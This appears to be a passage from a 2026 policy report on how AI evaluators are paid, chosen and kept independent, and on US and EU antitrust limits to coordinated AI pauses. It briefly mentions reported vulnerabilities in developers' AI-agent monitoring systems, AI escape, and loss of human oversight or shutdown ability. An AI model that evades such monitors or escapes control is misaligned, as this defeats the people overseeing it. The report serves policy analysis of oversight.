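The effects of payment can be much smaller when the company doesn't choose its auditor. Short, Toffel and Hugill's *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* analysed 16,795 audits carried out between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company did all of them, mostly for brands that wanted to know whether their suppliers used child labour, locked fire exits or underpaid workers.

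The auditors found 6.5 violations on average. They recorded 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had inspected the factory before. Teams recorded about 0.14 more violations for each extra course their best-trained auditor had taken. Unannounced visits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

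The auditors and payers were not assigned at random, so these figures are weaker evidence than Gujarat's. However, the study compared each factory with itself over time and accounted for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next. According to interviews, the auditing company also chose teams mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, rather than by how strict they were.

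An 8% drop is small compared with what happened in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually couldn't look for a more lenient auditor. If that is the explanation, who selects the evaluator may matter more than who pays, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Short and Toffel reviewed many studies in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* and found that private monitors, such as auditors, tend to be more lenient when they have known a company for a long time or could sell it other services.

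An evaluator's approach and training also matter, along with its strictness. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved more when the monitoring was cooperative and the auditors were highly trained. An evaluator can help a developer fix a problem without hiding it from everyone else.

### Three officially approved examiners that failed

#### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold silicone breast implants around the world. Around 2000, its managers started filling some of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that PIP kept these purchases out of its business records and falsified invoices to hide them. Hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants by the time investigators discovered the fraud in 2010.

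PIP needed a certificate to sell its implants in Europe, and it hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess it. TÜV was a notified body, meaning a government had formally approved it for this work. It assessed PIP at the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and PIP, which knew about every visit in advance, passed each time. TÜV never physically inspected the implants or audited PIP's business records.

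TÜV followed the rules, at least on these points. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. TÜV argues that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that PIP deceived it too. French criminal courts agreed that TÜV was a victim of the fraud.

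TÜV Rheinland fared worse in the civil cases. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, France's highest court confirmed in May 2023 that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that the court overturned all or part of the earlier judgments and sent the matter to another court in Lyon. Both accounts can be right, since a court can uphold a finding of fault and still send other questions back.

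Official approval showed that TÜV knew how to examine a manufacturer's quality system, but it gave TÜV no reason to turn up without warning and cut open an implant. PIP had chosen TÜV and was paying it, but nobody has shown that TÜV went easy on PIP to keep the contract. The case is better evidence that an evaluator's scope and access matter, since even an honest evaluator can be wrong for ten years if the company controls what it sees.

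European policymakers later moved to introduce surprise inspections, according to Citeline's *Surprise Inspections, And More, Coming Soon To The EU*. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting them to cases where there is already reason for suspicion, as Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) explains. The French authorities received information about possible problems with PIP's implants in 2009, about nine years after the fraud began. Such a rule might not have allowed a surprise inspection before 2009.

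#### Enron and the PCAOB

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five biggest accountancy firms, audited Enron, an American energy company that hid large debts and collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. An Andersen partner who refused to approve Enron's accounts would have put about $52 million a year in fees at risk. Another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, overstated its profits by billions of dollars.

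Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, employed licensed accountants, and the big accounting firms reviewed the quality of one another's work. A licence showed that an accountant had passed the exams, but unqualified accountants were not the problem at Enron. The reviewers were rivals that would soon need a review themselves, and developers who test each other's models have the same conflict of interest.

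In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work, and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. The Act also restricted the other services auditors can sell to their clients, and made independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditor.

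Companies still pay their own auditors, an arrangement Congress left in place. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. The Act requires only that the partner in charge of an audit change every five years.

The PCAOB's repeat checks were also vulnerable. The accountancy firm KPMG hired people from the board and used their contacts there to find out which of its audits the board planned to inspect. One of the people who leaked the plans was hoping for a job at KPMG. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty over this and over staff who cheated in training exams. Such checks work only if the firm doesn't know in advance which audits will be inspected, which is hard to guarantee when inspectors and auditors have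 the same career path.

#### Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing's own employees do much of the work of checking that Boeing's aircraft meet safety rules. It does this because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, and because the FAA could never afford to employ enough engineers to do all the checks itself. The FAA formally authorises Boeing to run the checks and supervises the unit that does them.

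The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 under this system. The aircraft's new software could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software.

Congressional investigators published results from a 2016 Boeing survey of its employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf. Of those who replied, 39% said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing paid them, set their deadlines and decided their promotions. FAA approval could establish that they were good engineers, but it couldn't make them independent of Boeing. A 2020 law now requires the FAA to approve these employees individually and lets it penalise managers who pressure them.

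The White House accord's internal safety teams will be in much the same position as those Boeing employees, but no agency like the FAA will oversee them. METR's embedded assessors work inside developers but are better protected because METR employs them.

### How AI evaluators support themselves

AI evaluators currently get their funding from a mix of donations and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Government institutes are funded by taxes, which exposes them to political pressure.

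METR refuses developers' fees, and that removes one of the six powers. The other powers look less reassuring when set beside the two systems in Gujarat:

| Who has the power | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The plant | A random draw | Anthropic |
| Payment | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors |
| Scope | Mostly state rules | Mostly state rules | METR and Anthropic, by agreement |
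| Access | The plant, which knew the date of the audit | The same, but with unannounced repeat checks | Anthropic |
| Editing | No formal power, but a plant could buy the report it wanted | No formal power | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Dismissal | The plant | Not the plant | Anthropic |

METR still seems more willing to criticise than most of Gujarat's auditors were under the old rules. It has said that Anthropic plausibly crossed a warning threshold, and it has reported new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. METR probably values its reputation more than any one developer's goodwill, and a lenient report that later proved wrong could ruin that reputation.

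This protection may weaken if more firms enter the market and compete on price and leniency, as they did in Gujarat. A very low price can be a warning sign. Brundage and colleagues think even their lowest level of audit costs at least $300,000, so a firm that offers the same work for $50,000 probably isn't running the tests. Outsiders could spot such prices if the six companies in the White House accord published what they are paying their auditors.

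#### Grants and free access

Donors can also have a stake in an evaluator's findings. A donor who owns shares in a developer has a reason to want favorable findings about it. One who gives money because AI seems dangerous may lose interest in an evaluator that keeps finding low risk. An evaluator can limit both problems by naming its large donors and securing funding commitments for several years, so that no donor can withdraw money over a single report.

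Free use of models is a kind of payment, although evaluators don't usually count it as one. The $600,000 of free credits that METR lost to an attacker gives some idea of what such gifts are worth. METR could probably afford to buy access to public models, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, if the developer refused. Turning down fees therefore doesn't remove the temptation to withhold findings to keep access.

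#### Jobs and side business

Developers can usually pay far more than a non-profit evaluator. A researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to avoid criticizing the company, even if no one offers a bribe. One who recently left Anthropic may judge former colleagues too kindly or too harshly.

A strict two-year ban on moving between evaluators and AI companies, in either direction, would prevent this conflict of interest. But the field is so small that the ban would exclude many of the people best able to do the work, and it might put young researchers off joining an evaluator. It would be more practical to have a narrower rule, under which evaluators could bar staff from examining any company they had worked for in the past two years, take them off work on a company as soon as they discussed a job there, and publish all moves to and from companies.

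An evaluator should have to choose between testing a developer's models and selling that developer other services. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* and the Enron case both suggest that monitors become more lenient when they sell other services to the companies they monitor. An evaluator that earns $1 million a year from testing a developer's models and $5 million from advising it has a lot to lose by writing a harsh report.

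### Could AI developers copy Gujarat?

A central fund is probably the easiest part to copy. Each developer could pay a levy in proportion to its spending on AI, and the fund would pay evaluators a fixed fee. For the largest developers, even a 0.1% levy would cover a moderately deep audit every year. But the developers shouldn't run the fund, because even if no single developer could punish an evaluator, all of them might prefer to pay for lenient ones.

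Insurers could also pay, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Insurer funding works best for ordinary accidents. An insurer whose policy covers at most $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for research into the worst cases. Brundage and colleagues also mention payments from business customers, but don't recommend any one way of paying because there is so little evidence beyond a few studies such as the Gujarat experiment.

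#### Assignment and rotation

A public body could assign evaluators at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Certified audit firms there had more capacity than the study needed, but perhaps only six organisations could assess a particular frontier AI developer in depth. If two had conflicts of interest and two were busy, the draw would be between the remaining two, and the developer could easily guess which one was coming. A random draw might also assign experts on deception to a biology problem.

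The public body could instead name three suitable evaluators and let the developer reject one without giving a reason. This would give the developer back a little power, but it would also let the developer object to an evaluator with poor security. Politicians would have to stay out of the choice, or the evaluator would depend on them instead of on the developer.

Regular rotation would be more disruptive than it is in a factory, because a new evaluator would need weeks to learn how a developer trains, monitors and uses its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. Rotating people rather than organisations would keep some of that knowledge. For example, METR could change the person who leads its work on Anthropic every three years and keep the rest of the team. The 4% drop in violations when an auditor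 returned to a factory suggests that rotating individuals would have a modest benefit, and the experience in Gujarat suggests that it wouldn't do much on its own.

#### Repeat checks

Repeat checks look like the best place to start, because developers could still choose their own evaluators at first. A second evaluator or a government institute would redo some of the first evaluator's tests without warning and publish any large differences. In one respect, this is easier with AI than with factory smoke, which changes from day to day, because a developer can save an exact copy of the model and its settings for both teams to test.

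Repeat checks would have to be more frequent for AI evaluators than for auditors in Gujarat. Suppose a dishonest auditor files ten false reports a year and each has a 20% chance of a repeat check. The chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that publishes only three large reports a year would have a 49% chance of being checked at least once. To raise that to about 88%, a second team would have to recheck half of the evaluator's reports. That would take a lot of time from the few hundred people who do this work, so the second team should repeat only the tests that matter most to the conclusion.

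Some conclusions don't rest on a measurement that a second team could repeat. Two honest experts could reach different answers from the same evidence about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be a mistake here, because they would earn more by guessing what the second team was likely to say. It would be better to have the second team write its assessment before seeing the first, and then publish both.

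All these reforms could backfire if developers responded by showing evaluators less. A pollution auditor in Gujarat needs a water sample and access to the chimney, but METR needed Anthropic's internal data, which Anthropic provided partly because it trusted METR. A developer might give an evaluator it didn't choose only a login and a few documents, leaving even a completely independent evaluator with very little to report. Random assignment would therefore need a legal right of access, like the right to unredacted records that licensed verifiers would get under the FRONTIER Act.

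## Whether an outside evaluator or agency makes cooperation between rivals lawful

Even an independent evaluator could serve an illegal agreement. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) for allegedly agreeing to slow down AI. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the United States and think a joint slowdown makes a subscription worth less.

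Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the subscribers' complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. The subscribers object to a private agreement between rivals, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

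### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade in some way, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", because such agreements almost always harm customers. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. If two bakeries agree to bake only 500 loaves a day each, a court will not consider their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If the two bakeries share a delivery van, a court would ask whether sharing it makes bread cheaper or leads the bakeries to stop competing.

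An agreement to delay releasing AI models looks a lot like an agreement among bakers to bake fewer loaves. Output falls during the delay, and each developer faces less pressure to compete because its rivals won't release anything better. Even good motives don't matter if a court applies the per se rule.

Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In the 1970s, a society of professional engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the rule of reason doesn't let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. Developers would therefore have to show that a pause helps competition in some way, not just that it might save lives. Even excellent evidence of danger from an outside evaluator wouldn't by itself meet that requirement.

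The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases, though only the Justice Department can prosecute companies criminally. Private plaintiffs who win get three times their losses. If an illegal slowdown cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, their losses would total $240 million. The companies would owe $720 million, and any one of them could have to pay the full amount.

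### The four versions of coordinated pausing

Felstead considers how section 1 would apply to each of the four versions of coordinated pausing.

| Version | Is there an agreement between rivals? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | No, if each developer really decides alone | Low |
| Pausing agreement | Yes | High, and courts might condemn it outright |
| Mutual auditor | Probably, even if each developer signs only with the auditor | Considerable, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
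| Legal duty to pause | No, the developers are obeying the law | None for what the law requires |

Voluntary pausing is fairly safe legally because a section 1 violation requires an agreement, and rivals who behave alike haven't necessarily made one. But public statements can come close to an offer. In a later article for Lawfare, Felstead quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so". If a rival replies "we will too", a court could see either two independent decisions or a bargain made in public. The subscribers' lawsuit depends largely on this distinction.

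A legal duty to stop removes the antitrust problem because each developer would have to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Companies can also lobby together for such a law, since antitrust law generally protects joint requests to the government. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation covering auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. However, a law that only requires testing wouldn't protect a private agreement about what to do when a model fails the tests.

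### What a mutual auditor changes

A mutual auditor makes a pause look less like a cartel. The auditor has no product to sell, and if it sets the test in advance, developers can't declare a danger just to avoid competing. It can also keep each developer's launch dates and technical details from its rivals, and end the pause once the danger is under control. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would help developers argue that the rule of reason should apply.

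In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to an agreement that limited output, because teams can't play one another without agreeing on rules. Developers could argue that safe frontier AI also needs common rules.

The analogy isn't very close, because a football team needs an opponent, whereas a developer can release a model without anybody's agreement. The colleges also lost the case. The Court found that their limits on televised games harmed competition and that they hadn't justified them, so an agreement judged under the rule of reason can still be unlawful.

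Having each developer sign a separate contract with the auditor probably wouldn't help much either. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a conspiracy among five publishers to raise e-book prices, even though each publisher had its own contract with Apple. Under a mutual auditor, each developer promises to pause when a rival's model fails, and it would be unlikely to promise this unless it expected its rivals to do the same. A court could easily treat the contracts as one agreement with the auditor at the centre.

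Whether the arrangement is lawful would depend heavily on its details. A test with a fixed pass mark is objective, but deciding which of a rival's models are "similar" to the one that failed takes judgement. If the developers chose the auditor, set the pass mark and could dismiss the auditor for being strict, a court might conclude that they were controlling output themselves. Accreditation would be useful evidence that the auditor is competent and impartial, but no American law makes a pause lawful because an accredited evaluator recommended it.

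In a more cautious design, developers would agree to let the auditor test their models and publish the results, but each would decide alone what to do about a failure. This gives customers better information, which antitrust law recognises as a benefit. The drawback is that if one developer paused after failing a test, a rival could carry on and take its customers, which a pausing agreement is meant to prevent.

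### What difference a government makes

A government's presence protects developers only if a law gives that presence some legal effect.

| What the government does | Effect on a joint pause |
|---|---|
| Requires developers to pause | Removes the antitrust risk for what the law requires |
| Approves their agreement under a law that grants protection | Protects them if they keep to the approved terms |
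| Receives notice of their agreement | No protection, unless a law attaches some to the notice |
| Attends their meetings or encourages them | No protection |

In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a formal way to get approval and the companies hadn't used it.

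The White House accord is open to the same objection. Its six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The president encouraged this, but no law exempts them from antitrust rules. If they agreed on a three-month delay at a meeting, an official there could keep them from discussing prices but couldn't make the delay legal. The Justice Department might choose not to sue, but subscribers still could. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to bring a claim, so an agreement made in 2026 could come before a court under the next president.

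The "narrow waiver" that Amodei wants would have a similar limit if it came from an agency. The Justice Department can say that it doesn't plan to sue, but it can't take away a subscriber's right to sue. Only Congress could do that, or the president using a power that Congress has already granted.

Government testing before release raises few antitrust problems when each developer makes its own agreement with a testing agency, but there is a risk when developers coordinate the terms. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of companies that want to offer the government more than the 30 days requested in the June executive order. If they all agreed to wait 90 days, the government would have more time for testing, but they would also be agreeing to delay their products.

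### The existing legal routes

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. This is probably right for testing and sharing information, but much less likely to be right for a joint pause.

| Route | What it offers | Joint testing | Joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason, and no tripling of damages if the companies give notice | Covered if there is a contract | Probably excluded |
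| Justice Department business review | A statement of whether the department plans to sue | Possible | Possible, but private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Guidelines on collaboration between competitors | Nothing since their withdrawal in December 2024 | No current guidance | No current guidance |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for sharing cyber threat information | Only where it concerns cyber threats | Not covered |
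| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A defence for actions under an approved agreement | Possible if it helps national defence | Possible if it helps national defence |

#### Joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. It covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research data, so two developers could design a test for deception together and run it on both their models. If they notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of making their agreement, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual losses. In the example above, damages would fall from $720 million to $240 million.

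The Act excludes agreements that restrict how participants market or distribute their products, which would probably include a joint pause. Felstead suggests changing the Act to allow safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. The Act also protects joint ventures only when they have a contract, which is a problem for researchers who need to warn a competitor urgently.

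The Act separately protects organisations that develop standards, and Felstead raises the possibility that a mutual auditor could qualify. The protection extends to checking products against the organisation's own standard, which is promising for the auditor. But the Act's definition excludes the companies that take part in these organisations, so the auditor could be judged under the rule of reason while the developers that paused on its advice were not.

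#### Letters and guidelines

In a business review, companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to take a position. Even a favourable answer describes only the department's present intention. The process often takes months, which is too slow for an emergency but would be fine for a permanent testing arrangement. Felstead sees no legal barrier to frontier developers requesting a review, though he wrote in 2025 that none had done so.

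The guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew in 2024 included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally not challenge. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. Neither would have helped much with an agreement among all the leading developers, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies judged larger collaborations.

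The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidelines in 2026. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, proposed a safety zone for sharing data that is aggregated, anonymous or old in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). This would suit an annual report on safety incidents better than an urgent warning about a model that had just escaped. Just Security found that the agencies still had no guidance on AI security, and antitrust experts were still asking for some in November.

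#### Cybersecurity and national defence

The 2015 cybersecurity law is the closest precedent for an AI exemption. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law shouldn't block companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Congress still decided that companies needed an exemption, partly because the announcement couldn't stop private lawsuits. A developer could probably use this exemption to tell a rival how an AI agent broke into a network, but not to share a new test for biological weapons. The exemption is temporary, and Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025.

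Section 708 is the most interesting route for a pause because it lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for the national defence, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims for carrying out those agreements. The attorney general must first find that an arrangement less harmful to competition could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. In 2020, the government used this power to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

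A pause to stop a model from helping people make biological weapons could plausibly count as national defence. CAISI could supply the test results, and the attorney general could check that the pause was no wider than necessary. But the president would have to want the agreement, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that the current administration doesn't want one.

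### The 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to settle the question. U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) comes from Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican. It would let companies share information and help one another, and also let them agree to delay or limit AI, if they did so to reduce one of six risks:

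- A hostile country, such as China or Russia, steals, copies or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.
- People lose much of their ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system.
- AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
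- AI is open to unauthorised access that could cause one of these harms or that benefits a hostile country.

Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing these risks. Under the bill's definition, only an "insubstantial" part of the conduct may have another purpose. Suppose three developers delay their new models for two months to fix a security flaw, and an employee at one of them writes in an internal email that the delay will also help it catch up. The subscribers' lawyers would quote that email, and the developer would have to persuade the court that the commercial motive was trivial. The developers could win the case under the exemption, but they might still face an expensive lawsuit.

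Before a joint delay begins, the companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They could begin the next day without approval, which makes sense in an emergency. But the bill doesn't limit how long a delay can last, and the department would have to keep the notice secret, so a customer or a small competitor might not find out why several companies had postponed their models at the same time.

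The attorney general could ask a court to stop the conduct if the companies failed to prove their defence. A court could also stop a delay made in good faith if the attorney general showed that it was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example by letting Chinese developers take the lead. The bill lists price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts as things it doesn't permit, but that list applies only to information sharing. For joint delays, the main protection against abuse is the exclusive-purpose rule.

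#### What the bill does for evaluators

The bill mentions evaluators and auditors only in its description of the fourth risk, as people who could lose the ability to oversee an AI system. It gives them no part in deciding whether a danger is real, how long a delay should last or when to end it. A private evaluator such as METR could still benefit from the exemption, which covers private organisations generally. A developer could warn METR about a dangerous model, and METR could pass the warning to other developers, under the same conditions as everyone else.

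The bill could easily give evaluators a larger role. It could let developers begin a delay immediately but require an accredited evaluator or CAISI to confirm the danger within 30 days. The delay would end if neither confirmed it, and would otherwise expire after three months unless the evaluator or CAISI examined the evidence again. This would address much of the concern about secrecy and open-ended delays, and give developers independent evidence to show a court.

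#### Its prospects

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), H.R. 9914, went to the House Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. Its supporters include Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act. AIP's science legislation tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action on the Senate version, S. 5105, beyond its introduction.

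Supporters have also tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June, Bob Latta, who later introduced the House bill, proposed an amendment with an earlier version of the wording (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption, but this attempt seems to have failed. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027.

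### Does the law really stop developers from cooperating?

Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified to Congress about distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model to copy its abilities. In the passages that Just Security quotes, he said that the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it".

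This is better evidence than a general complaint about lawyers. American developers share an interest in stopping Chinese companies from copying their models, so rivalry gives them little reason to avoid the conversation, and fear of legal trouble is a plausible explanation. Just Security also reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers in private, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all described antitrust law as a barrier.

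But most of these witnesses want the law to change. The Just Security article comes from people who developed an earlier proposal for an exemption and advised the bill's sponsors. Google supports the bill, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). A company also looks better citing legal advice than admitting that it doesn't want to help a competitor.

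Developers have cooperated when they wanted to. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without an exemption, and the Frontier Model Forum's members share information about threats. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month. Antitrust law allows any developer to stop training on its own, so it can't explain why others continued. Just Security concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

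Whether legal fear or rivalry is the bigger obstacle probably depends on the kind of cooperation. Legal fear may well explain much of the silence about distillation, where the companies' interests mostly align. For pauses, rivalry seems at least as important, because the leading developer has the most to lose from stopping. An exemption would let developers sign an agreement to pause, but it wouldn't make the leader want to sign. A business review request for a narrow project, such as joint testing of unreleased models, would be an easy way to find out how much of the problem is legal.

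### Safety standards that shut out competitors

Opponents of an exemption worry that the largest developers would use it against everyone else. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he isn't hostile to guidance in general.

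American companies have misused safety standards before. In the 1950s, a maker of gas heaters complained that a trade association had refused its heater a seal of approval after unfair tests, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to go ahead in 1961. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members to keep plastic pipes out of its model code. The plan succeeded by 394 votes to 390, but a jury later found that it had unreasonably restrained trade.

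An AI standard could have the same effect even if nobody rigs a vote. Suppose the leading developers agree to supply models only to cloud companies that require an accredited evaluator's approval. The cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' proposed scheme costs about $300,000. That is 10% of annual revenue for a start-up with sales of $3 million, and about 0.0015% for a developer with sales of $20 billion. If the leading developers have also booked the few accredited evaluators for the next nine months, the start-up can't sell its model even if it is safe.

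A joint pause could also protect the companies already ahead. If they stop releasing models but keep their customers, a new competitor that also has to stop may run out of money. If the new competitor isn't part of the agreement, the others might present it as reckless and press customers to avoid it.

Several safeguards would reduce these risks. The organisation that sets the standard could include start-ups, customers and independent scientists, publish the reasons for its decisions and let companies appeal to people outside the industry. Tests should apply to models with dangerous abilities, whatever the size of the developer, and a central fund could pay for small companies' audits. Evaluators should have to serve newcomers on the same terms as large companies, and customers should be free to accept an equally good test from a different evaluator.

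The 2026 bill instead relies mostly on the companies' burden of proof. It also withholds protection from companies that receive information unless they have reasonable controls against using it for other purposes. According to Just Security, these safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". They would probably deter a crude cartel, but they do less to prevent a standard that is adopted in good faith and is still too expensive for small companies.

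Hardly any of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted Congress to write an exemption for AI. Most thought that courts could handle safety cooperation under the rule of reason, preferably with help from agency guidance or business reviews. One warned about the "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance is easier to change than a law, but it would leave developers exposed to lawsuits like the one from September.

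### The European Union

Developers that sell their models worldwide also have to obey EU competition law, and an American exemption wouldn't protect them from it. Under EU law, companies normally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal, though the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, writes that Amodei can ask the American government for a waiver but that "Europe has nobody to ask". The claim about Europe is slightly too strong, because companies can ask the Commission for this guidance.

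The EU bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet four conditions. Such an agreement must improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave real competition in place. An independent evaluator could help meet the third condition by showing that a pause lasted no longer than the danger required. The fourth would be hard to meet if every leading developer stopped at once.

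A separate regulation automatically exempts many joint research projects. For competitors, it generally applies only if their combined market share is 25% or less, so it is more likely to cover two small developers than the market leaders. It also excludes agreements that limit output or sales, much as the American research law does. Larger developers can still test models together, but they have to show that their project meets the four general conditions.

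In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The Commission treated the agreement as a cartel even though it was about technical progress and not prices. The case differs in an important way from a pause in AI development, because the carmakers restricted a safety improvement, while developers in a pause would be trying to make one. But a developer that wrongly judged its own pausing agreement to be legal could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.
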